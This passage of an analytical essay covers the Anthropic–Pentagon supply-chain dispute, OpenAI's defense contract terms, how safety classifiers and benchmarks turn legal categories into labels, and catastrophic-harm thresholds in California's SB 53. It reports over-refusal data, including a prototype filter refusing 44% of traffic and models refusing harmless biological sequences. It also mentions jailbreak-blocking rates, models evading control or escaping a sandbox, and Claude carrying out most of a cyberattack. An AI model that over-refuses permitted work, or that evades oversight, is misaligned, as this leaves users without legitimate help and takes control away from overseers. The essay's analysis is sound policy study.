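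The timeline gives the appeals court some support, because Hegseth's ultimatum was about the clause. Michael's memorandum supports Lin. Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which has nothing to do with how Claude works.

The department can keep Claude out of its systems for now because it needs only one valid exclusion. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's business with several other agencies and its ordinary dealings with military contractors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported at the time of the ruling that the government was expected to appeal.

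On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its petition that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

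### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The first two are the limits Anthropic had insisted on. OpenAI also published what it called the relevant contract language, which is considerably weaker than the red lines.

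The general permission allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and established safety and oversight protocols. The department sets its own operational requirements, and the published text does not name the protocols. Anthropic refused to accept this clause without its two exceptions.

The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the limit applies only where another rule already requires that control. The most likely such rule is Directive 3000.09, but it requires human judgment, which can be exercised even when a weapon picks its own targets. Read literally, the clause would not stop the department from using an OpenAI model to direct the drones over the desert if the commander had exercised appropriate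 judgment before launch.

The clause has some substance. In its 2022 nuclear policy, for example, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the clause is much weaker than OpenAI's flat statement that nobody will use its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

**Other high-stakes decisions.** The system will not take over decisions that require a human decision-maker's approval "under the same authorities". If no law or policy requires a person to approve a decision, such as which soldiers lose their security clearances, this clause likewise adds no requirement.

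Any use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must go through rigorous verification, validation and testing under the directive dated 25 January 2023. The department already had to do this. The requirement also implies that AI may be put into autonomous weapons, since it covers how to test it.

**Intelligence and policing.** The department will handle private information in accordance with the Fourth Amendment, the main surveillance statutes, a presidential order on intelligence and its own directives. It will not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, or for domestic law enforcement except as the law permits. Almost all of these terms restate existing duties. "Unconstrained" is also an odd word to use, because a surveillance program with any rules is arguably constrained.

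On March 2, three days after the agreement, OpenAI and the department added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. They specified that the ban covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sources.

This addition matters most. Under the original wording, if the department had bought phone location records from a data broker and used a model to work out who had attended a protest, it could have argued that data for sale on the open market is not private. The new wording explicitly covers this practice, which American law does not clearly prohibit. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

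Some gaps remain. A search for foreign agents that swept up thousands of Americans might not count as "intentional" surveillance of them. The sentence also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which the department could read as a promise to do only what those laws already require. OpenAI would presumably answer that the next sentence, beginning "For the avoidance of doubt", rules out this reading.

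OpenAI says that later changes in the law cannot weaken these protections, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". In the published language, only the sentence on testing supports this, because it cites a dated document. The weapons clause refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires", with no date, and lawyers would ordinarily take "applicable law" to mean the law in force when someone uses the system. The years in the names of the surveillance statutes don't tie the contract to a particular version either, since the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 has kept its name through many amendments.

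If Hegseth rewrote Directive 3000.09 to require less human involvement, OpenAI could insist on the 2023 testing standard, but it would have a much weaker argument that the old policy still governed which weapons the model could direct. Lawyers who want a contract to keep using the current version of a rule usually write "as in effect on" a particular date. An unpublished part of the contract may include such wording, but it would still preserve a directive that allows autonomous weapons.

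OpenAI's stronger protections are technical. It runs the models only in the cloud, keeps full discretion over its safety filters, and has engineers with security clearances working with the department. These arrangements give it far more practical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device. That is probably true of a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets for drones that stay connected, and OpenAI's filters and staff would then have to catch that use.

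The technical controls are also hard to reconcile with the permission for all lawful purposes. If OpenAI's classifier blocked a lawful operation, it would be exercising the kind of veto that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning does not depend on motive, so the department could in principle call OpenAI a supply-chain risk for the reason it gave in Anthropic's case. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not have received that label.

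### Should the government or the vendor set the limits?

The government's case begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money for a weapon, and courts can hear complaints about illegal surveillance, but nobody elected Amodei or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Amodei accepted part of this argument, saying that the department, not private companies, "makes military decisions".

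Another argument against company restrictions is practical. A phrase like "lethal autonomous warfare" is ambiguous, and an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company's lawyers to decide whether a supervised drone swarm counts. Thayer (2026), speaking for a think tank that supports the Trump administration's position, objected specifically to this uncertainty in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. The uncertainty grows if a targeting system combines models from four companies, each with its own rules. A military also has to know that a product it depends on will work, so it has reason to avoid suppliers that can veto its use in particular operations.

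Company limits on military use may not last. OpenAI and Google both dropped military restrictions with little warning and without consulting anyone outside the company. People who want a durable ban on autonomous weapons would do better with a statute than with a usage policy, which a company can change quickly.

Critics reply that "lawful" is a weak standard when the law hasn't caught up with the technology. American surveillance law developed when watching one person took a team of people, so the cost protected most of the population. In 2018 the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant for location records held by phone companies, but it did not settle whether agencies may buy similar data from a broker. An AI model could combine purchased records of where millions of people sleep, worship and shop. Each purchase might be legal, even though no legislature voted for the resulting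 system.

The gap is larger for autonomous weapons because the main limits are in a directive that the department writes for itself. A promise to follow "Department policy" therefore lets the department, as the customer, set most of its own restrictions. The appeal to democratic control is less convincing when Congress has not voted on the rule.

Vendors also know things about their products that their customers may not. An aircraft maker that says its wings may fail above a certain speed is not usurping the air force's authority to plan missions. A company that declines a contract doesn't have a veto if the government can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that the government could, and within days the department had a deal with OpenAI. Amodei had offered to help the department switch.

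The vendor's case seems stronger on surveillance than on weapons. The Pentagon tests AI models before using them and could measure how often Claude misidentifies a target, so it doesn't have to take Anthropic's word about reliability. If the results were bad, it could reasonably choose a different model or keep a person in the loop. But testing can't determine whether the department should compile profiles of Americans from data it is allowed to buy.

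The surveillance terms OpenAI announced on March 2 also weaken the department's claim that it could not accept limits beyond the law. If OpenAI described the terms accurately, the department accepted such a limit from one company the day before it formally excluded another. The department was consistent if the terms add nothing to the law, but in that case OpenAI overstated them to its customers and employees.

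Congress could resolve much of this. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could write the directive's requirements into law or restrict funds for particular uses of AI models, and members have introduced related bills. A statute requiring a person to approve each target would bind the department regardless of its supplier's terms. It would also give the condition in OpenAI's weapons clause a legal requirement to refer to.

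## Turning legal categories into classifier labels

Lawyers for the Pentagon and OpenAI can argue for months about what "lawful" means in a contract, but a classifier must sort a message into a category such as "nonviolent crimes" before the user notices a delay. To build the classifier, designers name and define each category, write guidance for difficult cases and collect example prompts. People or other models label the examples, and the designers train the classifier on those labels. The classifier then gives each new message a score, and whoever runs it sets the score above which messages are blocked.

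### A law against teaching bomb-making

Section 842(p) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code includes much that is never part of a classifier's input. Congress passed it in 1999, when bomb recipes were spreading on the internet. The law covers teaching someone to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information on the subject. Either act is a crime only if the person intends the information to further a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient plans to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

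The Justice Department had recommended a condition of this kind in 1997 because a broader ban would have conflicted with the First Amendment. Much of the same information was already in library books.

Suppose a chemistry teacher preparing a lesson on industrial accidents asks a chatbot why ammonium nitrate fertilizer can explode, and a man planning an attack asks the same question. A human chemist could lawfully answer the teacher. Answering the man would be a crime if she knew about his plan, but not if she didn't know and had no such aim herself.

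| Part of the offense | What a court can examine | What a classifier can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching or distributing information | What the defendant said, wrote or demonstrated | The model's reply |
| The subject is an explosive or other listed weapon | Documents and expert testimony | The words of the conversation |
| Intent or knowledge | Messages, purchases and witnesses | Whatever the user reveals |
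| A planned federal crime of violence | Evidence of the plan | Whatever the user reveals |

If a chemistry teacher and someone plotting an attack ask the same question, a classifier that reads only the question must give them the same score. Its designers can block both or answer both. They can also look for evidence outside the conversation, as companies do when they verify security testers, but few chemistry teachers will apply for verification to plan a lesson.

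### Llama Guard

Meta released the first version of its Llama Guard classifier in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built it, in more detail than most companies give. Meta started with six categories, including "Criminal Planning" and "Guns & Illegal Weapons".

The weapons definition covers statements that encourage or condone specific weapons crimes or "could help people" carry them out, including instructions for making a weapon. Under the "could help" wording, the label depends on what the text might make possible, whereas liability under section 842(p) depends on the speaker's intent or knowledge.

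The definition still depends on the law because it refers to the "illegal" acquisition, creation or use of weapons. Under federal law, an American can generally build a rifle at home for personal use, but doing so in Britain would usually be a crime. The drug category has the same problem with cannabis, which is legal in only some American states. Llama Guard can't reliably determine from its input where the user is.

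Inan and colleagues took their opening prompts from a public collection that Anthropic had made to study harmful requests. They had a Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some not, and Meta's own testers labeled each prompt and reply, producing 13,997 labeled pairs. Of the prompts, 3,915 were about criminal planning and only 166 were about guns and illegal weapons. The team set aside a quarter of the data for testing, so the classifier probably learned the weapons category from about 125 prompts, which is very few for a category that covers pistols, explosives, germs and nerve gas.

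Inan and colleagues also trained the classifier to follow whatever list of categories it was given. They sometimes deleted the category that an example violated and changthe example's label to "safe". The label therefore means only that the text violates none of the categories supplied, so a request for a bomb recipe is "safe" if the operator's list has no category that covers it.

Llama Guard's answer begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to "unsafe" serves as the score. Suppose a question about cleaning a hunting rifle gets a score of 30%. An operator with a cut-off of 50% would allow the question, while one with a cut-off of 20% would block it, even though both use the same definition of harm.

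The classifier's score mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about what the category means, and it also depends on whether the training data included similar questions. It is therefore not the probability that the user is a criminal. This makes the cut-off different from a standard of proof such as "beyond reasonable doubt", which a jury applies to the facts of a case after a judge has explained the law.

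### AILuminate

The MLCommons benchmark is meant to grade chatbots rather than block their replies. It still needs a classifier, because there are too many replies for people to read. Ghosh and colleagues define each category by what a reply may and may not do. Under "Indiscriminate Weapons (CBRNE)", a reply may describe how such weapons are made or used, but it may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" their creation.

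Read literally, the ban in this category covers making a weapon but not using one, whereas section 842(p) covers both. A reply that helped someone release a stolen nerve agent would presumably fall under violent crimes instead. AILuminate lists arson as a nonviolent crime, and the FBI counts it as a property crime in its statistics, but a federal sentencing law counts it as a violent felony. A designer who borrows the phrase "violent crime" from law therefore has to choose which legal definition to use.

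The labeling guide answers some questions that the definitions leave open. It tells graders to assume benign intent when a prompt or reply is truly ambiguous. This resembles the rule of lenity, under which American courts resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The guide allows a character in a story to urge an accomplice to rob a bank, but it doesn't allow the chatbot to urge the user to do so. It also treats a reply that combines available facts into a plan of action as giving uncommon knowledge, which makes it stricter than export law about published information.

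MLCommons bought 24,000 prompts from outside suppliers and divided them into a practice set and a confidential official set, each with 1,000 prompts per category. The suppliers wrote every prompt in the voice of a malicious or vulnerable user, so the test includes no requests from ordinary users such as a chemistry teacher. A chatbot that refused every request would get the top grade, because the grade depends only on the percentage of replies that break the rules.

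Three people labeled each reply used to train the classifier, and the majority decided, so a two-to-one split produced the same label as a unanimous vote. Ghosh and colleagues then combined several models and tuned them to miss as few bad replies as possible, accepting that they would wrongly flag many good ones. That is reasonable for a benchmark, since the same error affects its reference systems, but it would be a poor choice for a filter that customers have to use.

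### Anthropic's lists of allowed and disallowed content

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers start from one area of danger instead of a general list of crimes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls its written rules a "constitution", which sorts content into harmful and harmless categories. In the chemical weapons example, harmful content includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production, while harmless content includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.

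These entries describe steps toward a weapon, as a threat model does, rather than an offense. The law still matters, because somebody has to decide which chemicals are "restricted", and the obvious sources are treaty schedules and export lists. But the rules mostly consider how far an answer would take someone toward a weapon, rather than who is asking. The chemistry teacher gets an answer if her question resembles a school lesson, and the plotter can get the same answer, but it teaches him only what the lesson would.

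A language model writes thousands of prompts and replies for both halves, and other steps translate and rephrase them. Sharma and colleagues then train two classifiers on the results. One reads what the user sends. The other reads the model's reply as it appears, updates its score with each new fragment of text, and stops the reply if the score passes the cut-off.

They set limits on false alarms and then chose the cut-offs that caught the most attacks within those limits. On one set of ordinary multi-turn conversations, for example, the filters could raise the rate of wrongful blocks by at most half a percentage point. Someone had to decide that this increase was acceptable, since the limit could not have come from chemical weapons law.

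The limits were needed because an early prototype, though hard to defeat, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. For a later version, which covered only chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the harmless half of the rules and reset the cut-offs. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. It blocked 95% of a set of attempts to get around its safeguards, while the same model without the classifiers blocked 14%. It also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

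Anthropic has since reduced both the extra computing and the wrongful refusals. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, cites company figures that newer classifiers add roughly 1% to computing and wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month. Such averages can hide higher rates for particular groups. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions, so chemists and their students are probably refused wrongly more often than the average user.

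Other developers have also written down what is allowed. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier whose rules list the legitimate uses next to each prohibited one and assign each category to one of four risk tiers. CBRN is in the "critical" tier, which leaves little room for harmless discussion, while drugs and fraud are in a "moderate" tier, which leaves much more. Unlike the CBRN rules, the violence rules must also allow for figures of speech such as "I could murder a sandwich."

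The tiers let designers accept more false alarms where a missed detection could be catastrophic. Criminal law also treats grave offenses more severely, but mainly through harsher sentences, and the standard of proof is the same for murder as for burglary.

### False alarms when attackers are rare

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when very few prompts are malicious. Suppose a hypothetical company receives 10 million prompts, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of the malicious prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would correctly flag 95 prompts and wrongly flag about 10,000.

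The classifier flags 95 malicious prompts and misses five. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 benign prompts, or about 10,000. Only about 0.9% of the flagged prompts (95 of about 10,095) are therefore malicious. For half of the flags to be correct, the company would have to cut its false-positive rate to about one in 105,000.

How much these false positives matter depends on what the company does after a flag. If it only blocks the answer, it annoys about 10,000 innocent users and stops 95 dangerous requests, which might be acceptable for questions about nerve agents but not for questions about shoplifting. If it closed every flagged account or reported every flagged user to the police, it would wrong more than 100 innocent people for each malicious one it caught. A flag alone would not be enough evidence for a criminal conviction. Klyman warned in 2024 that stricter enforcement of usage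 policies could require closer monitoring of users and increase false refusals.

A company can reduce the problem with a second check. In the same example, suppose a better classifier reviews the flagged prompts, clears 99% of the innocent ones and keeps 95% of the malicious ones. About 100 false flags and 90 true ones would remain. This adds little computation because the second classifier reviews only about one prompt in 1,000. *Exstill* notes a drawback: the second classifier never reviews prompts that the first one fails to flag. The example is optimistic, because a second classifier is more likely than average to flag an innocent question that the first one wrongly flagged.

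False refusals can vary greatly even among models from one company. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models screened biological sequences, some of which coded for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins but also 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused slightly fewer toxins (76%) and far fewer harmless sequences (7%). Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost no harmless sequences, but it also let every toxin through.

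Anthropic's usage policy applies to all three models, so the wording of its rule on biological weapons cannot explain the difference between them. Training and safeguards matter at least as much as the wording. A refusal is weak evidence that a model has detected a hazard, since it may have detected only a sensitive subject.

### AIR-Bench and tests built on regulations

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to build a safety test directly from regulations and company policies. It has 5,694 prompts covering the 314 risks in the AIR taxonomy. Language models drafted the prompts and people revised them. Some versions used unusual dialects, and others claimed the backing of an authority. GPT-4o graded the replies with separate instructions for each risk, and its grades agreed closely with those of human graders.

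Across the 22 models tested, all now obsolete, the average refusal rate ranged from 15% for Databricks' DBRX Instruct to 89% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The models were most consistent in refusing hate speech. They were least likely to refuse requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine, finance and law, and even the Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of those.

Refusal rates varied widely within broad categories. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 70% of requests to make automated decisions about people, including more than 90% of those that involved social scoring, profiling or insurance, but fewer than 20% of those about jobs or housing.

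Zeng and colleagues also grouped the results by jurisdiction and concluded that no model fully matched the EU AI Act. That conclusion treats refusal as compliance. One prompt asks the model, acting as a bank's assistant, to decide whether a customer with a credit score of 720 should get a $50,000 loan. The Act puts credit scoring in its high-risk tier, so credit scoring is legal if the companies involved meet that tier's requirements, but the prompt doesn't show whether they have.

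They also linked OpenAI's removal of its military ban in January 2024 to two newer versions of GPT-3.5 refusing fewer than 10% of prompts on the subject. But one of those versions dates from November 2023, before the ban was removed. Average refusal rates across the risks in OpenAI's policy also fell, from above 60% in older versions to below 40% in the newest, so the models had probably become more permissive in general.

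AIR-Bench's prompts make the test easier than real use. Zeng and colleagues wrote each one so that a human reader would clearly see the risky intention, which in legal terms is the mental element. The benchmark can show whether a model refuses someone who sounds like a criminal, but not much about how it treats a teacher and a plotter whose requests are worded alike.

SafeLawBench, published in 2025, tested knowledge of the law more directly, with nearly 25,000 multiple-choice questions based on legal standards. The best models at the time got about four in five right. Today's models would surely do better, but applying the law also requires knowing the facts. A lawyer who knew section 842(p) by heart could not tell from one sentence about fertilizer whether a crime was under way. Classifiers that accept new rules from the operator, such as SingGuard, have the same difficulty, because even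 an entire statute does not include the facts a court would use to apply it.

### Whether legal definitions make labels more consistent

Recent evidence suggests that giving a category a legal name does not by itself produce consistent labels, even though lawyers have spent centuries defining crimes. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had GPT-5.4 label 392 test conversations under six definitions of each category, including those of Llama Guard 3 and AILuminate. Because the same model did all the labeling, differences between its labels came mainly from the definitions.

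Any two sets of labels disagreed on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech and 209 to 587 for nonviolent crime. Both ranges include comparisons with a set of human labels. Nonviolent crime had more disagreement even though it sounds like the more legal category and most hate speech is not a crime in the United States. Nonviolent crime ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing and hacking, and a definition of one or two sentences doesn't establish which of these the designers meant to include.

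Berlin and Swanda then tried much longer definitions, with required elements, exclusions and worked examples. The one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. They tested these on real ChatGPT conversations, where most cases are easy. With one-paragraph definitions, other models' labels differed from those of Claude Opus 4.6 on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000. With the long definitions, the stronger models' labels differed from its labels on fewer than three per 1,000.

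Much of the improvement came from explicit exclusions, such as fiction with no real target. Another excluded civil and regulatory violations, so that a breach of contract would not count as a crime. Writing down this basic legal distinction helped because the models had not applied it reliably, even though the name "nonviolent crime" implied it.

People applied the long definitions less consistently than models did. Three human annotators who had the full document disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 test conversations about nonviolent crime, compared with 84 for three leading models. Some people put a conversation under a related heading, such as financial harm, without also labeling it as a crime. Others reacted to alarming words without working through the rules.

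A small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, made a similar mistake. When it disagreed with Opus 4.6, it was the stricter one 93% of the time, because it matched harmful keywords and ignored the exclusions that followed them. This matters in practice because companies often use small classifiers to save money, and these may learn to recognize a crime's vocabulary but not its exceptions. Llama Guard used the smallest Llama 2 model. Designers can train a small model on examples labeled by a large one, but they would still have to check that the small model applies the exceptions.

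Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, and were testing their own method. They did not publish the definitions or test any CBRN category. Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are accurate, because three models can all apply a bad rule in the same way.

Their method also labels intent separately from content, which earlier classifiers usually combined. If a user asks for help defaming a coworker and the model refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. The reverse happens when a user asks for a summary of a forum thread without knowing that it is full of abuse. The intent label restores part of the mental element, and a company could use it to investigate the first user and leave the second alone. But the label depends on what the user writes, so someone planning an attack who asks only about fertilizer gets the same label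 as the teacher.

Most of the remaining disagreements among the strongest models were over ambiguous conversations. The models cited different rules from the same document. A human could settle these cases only by deciding in advance how suspicious to be of the user.

Courts also have to choose between plausible readings of a text, and they have developed conventions for doing so. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tests whether those conventions would help AI models. He, Nadeem and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude and asked five open models whether replies in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", in more than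 85%.

The measure of disagreement was entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of the five judges that gave each answer. Entropy is zero when all five agree and rises as the split gets closer to even. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.72 for a four-to-one split and about 0.97 for a three-to-two split.

For the five rules with the most disagreement, He and colleagues then told the models how to interpret the text. One instruction was to read it narrowly, like a judge who keeps to the words of a statute. Another was to read it broadly, like a judge who looks to the statute's purpose. Ten more came from specific conventions of statutory interpretation. Disagreement was usually highest or nearly highest when the models had no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's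 benefit.

Without further guidance, the models tended to interpret the rules broadly. A classifier that does the same with a crime category will tend to block too much. The rule of lenity does the opposite, since it has courts read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly, in the defendant's favor. AILuminate's instruction to assume benign intent also favors a narrower reading. A company could deliberately set how broadly its classifier reads each category, with a similar instruction for minor crimes and a stricter one for nerve agents.

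He and colleagues also had a model rewrite ambiguous rules until different interpretations produced more similar judgments, much as an agency issues regulations to clarify a vague statute. This improved consistency too. But most of the rules they tested were broad statements of values rather than definitions of crimes, so the results apply only indirectly to a category such as illegal weapons.

The two studies suggest that legal methods help more than legal vocabulary. Statutes become more predictable as courts decide cases, agencies write regulations and lawyers learn the exceptions. Borrowing a category name from law doesn't bring this predictability with it, but a labeling guide full of decided examples can supply some of it. Neither study compared a complete statutory definition with an equally detailed technical one, so they don't show whether a classifier would do better with the law's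 own wording.

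## Catastrophic-harm thresholds in frameworks and statutes

AI companies took labels such as "nonviolent crime" from law, but the definition of an AI catastrophe came mostly from the companies themselves. They wrote early versions in 2023, which legislators in California, New York and the European Union adapted. The companies then wrote new documents to comply with the laws.

### From voluntary promises to statutes

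In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made a set of voluntary promises at the White House. They agreed to test for, among other things, ways AI could "lower barriers to entry" for making chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework followed in December, with the same dollar figure.

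President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, between the releases of those two frameworks. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety". Those words come from the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure, which lists the same items in the same order. The order's examples of dangerous abilities were closer to the companies' promises: lowering the "barrier of entry" to CBRN weapons for non-experts, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

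The order also required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's law still defines a frontier model with exactly the same phrase the order used, "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations".

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in August 2024. Its definition of "critical harm" included mass casualties from CBRN weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Other harms of similar severity also qualified. Developers would have needed yearly outside audits and a way to shut their models down.

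Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law he signed a year later also covers only large models.

In July 2025, the EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, lists the four "systemic risks" that a developer must always assess: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", so a version of the 2023 phrase appears in Europe too. None of the four descriptions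 specifies a number of deaths or a dollar amount.

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law explicitly draws on the companies' own practices. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature credits the major developers with having "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice.

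New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with its own definition of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments also removed a ban on developers releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Document | Date | People harmed | Damage |
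|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first framework | September 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's first framework | December 2023 | "Many" people killed or severely harmed | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | September 2024 | "Mass casualties" | $500 million |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | June 2025 | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion |
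| SB 53, draft | July 2025 | More than 100 deaths | $1 billion |
| SB 53, as signed | September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |

The draft figures for SB 53 come from a July 2025 committee analysis by the California Assembly. The number of people was halved within about two months, which looks more like bargaining than calculation. Still, the final pair of thresholds is not absurd, since it equates one person killed or seriously injured with about $20 million in damage, and American transport officials value preventing a death at roughly $13 million. Anthropic's first pair implies roughly $100 million per death.

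The states' thresholds are far lower than the companies', but crossing them has smaller consequences. Anthropic and OpenAI set theirs to identify dangers that could justify delaying a model. California mostly uses its threshold to decide what companies must write about and report, and it makes sense to require this at a lower level of harm than would justify stopping a product.

### The definition in SB 53

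SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
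- evades the control of its developer or user

A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The law does not forbid anyone to release a dangerous model. Companies set their own capability thresholds, so the law's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion don't determine when a model needs stronger safeguards.

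### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose someone uses a model's expert help to make a nerve agent, then kills 40 people on a train in March and another 40 in June. If the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident, neither attack meets it on deaths alone. Each would probably still meet it, because only 11 serious injuries would be needed. The 1995 Tokyo subway attack killed more than a dozen people and severely injured about 50, so it would probably narrowly meet the threshold too.

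The developer also has to judge the risk in advance. A model that could help someone kill 40 people on a train could foreseeably help someone kill 60 on a fuller one. The exact threshold therefore matters less for planning than for deciding afterward whether an event counted as a catastrophe.

The phrase "single incident" could cause more trouble, because the law doesn't define it. After September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and his insurers fought for years over whether the two plane strikes were one "occurrence" or two. Juries found one occurrence under some insurers' policies and two under others. The single-incident condition also leaves out harm that accumulates. If 40 unconnected people each used the same model's help to kill three others, 120 people would die without any single incident reaching the threshold.

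The definition has a larger gap for cyberattacks directed by a human. A gang could use a model to break into hospital networks, with a member approving each step, and cause the deaths of 60 patients. This attack would fall outside all three parts of the definition because the model didn't help with a CBRN weapon, had human supervision, and did what its user wanted. Yet it resembles the attacks on infrastructure that companies and security agencies have reported. SB 1047 would have covered a model "providing precise instructions" for such an attack if the hospitals counted as critical infrastructure.

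"Meaningful" is also hard to apply. In the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work by the company's estimate, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions. A prosecutor could call that supervision nominal, while the developer could reply that choosing the targets and approving the data theft were the most important decisions.

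The same requirement affects the dollar threshold. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. SB 53 counts intangible property, so an AI agent that did this unsupervised would meet the threshold, but one working under the hackers' supervision would not. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count in either case, and a later analysis by the California Assembly lists lost equity value among the exclusions.

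The references to crimes create a different problem. Suppose an unsupervised model running a chemical plant misreads a sensor, opens the wrong valve and kills 60 workers. The same mistake by a human operator would ordinarily not be murder, which requires a guilty state of mind. The model also didn't evade anyone's control. SB 1047 was more likely to cover the accident because it included crimes of recklessness and gross negligence. SB 53 names four crimes but doesn't explain how to decide whether a model had the state of mind they require.

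SB 53 excludes information that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion applies if a model repeats a paragraph from a chemistry textbook. If a model instead takes facts from 30 papers, resolves their contradictions and puts the steps in order, the natural reading is that the exclusion doesn't cover the resulting plan, because only the individual facts were public. On that reading, SB 53 is stricter than export law on this point. The exclusion also covers only "information", so it would not obviously protect an agent that ordered the equipment.

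A competitor's chatbot doesn't count as a public source, so a company can't excuse its model by pointing out that every other model gives the same answer. Google's approach does allow a comparison with other public models. But people increasingly publish text that a model wrote. If someone posted a chatbot's recipe on a website, a court would have to decide whether the source was the website or the chatbot.

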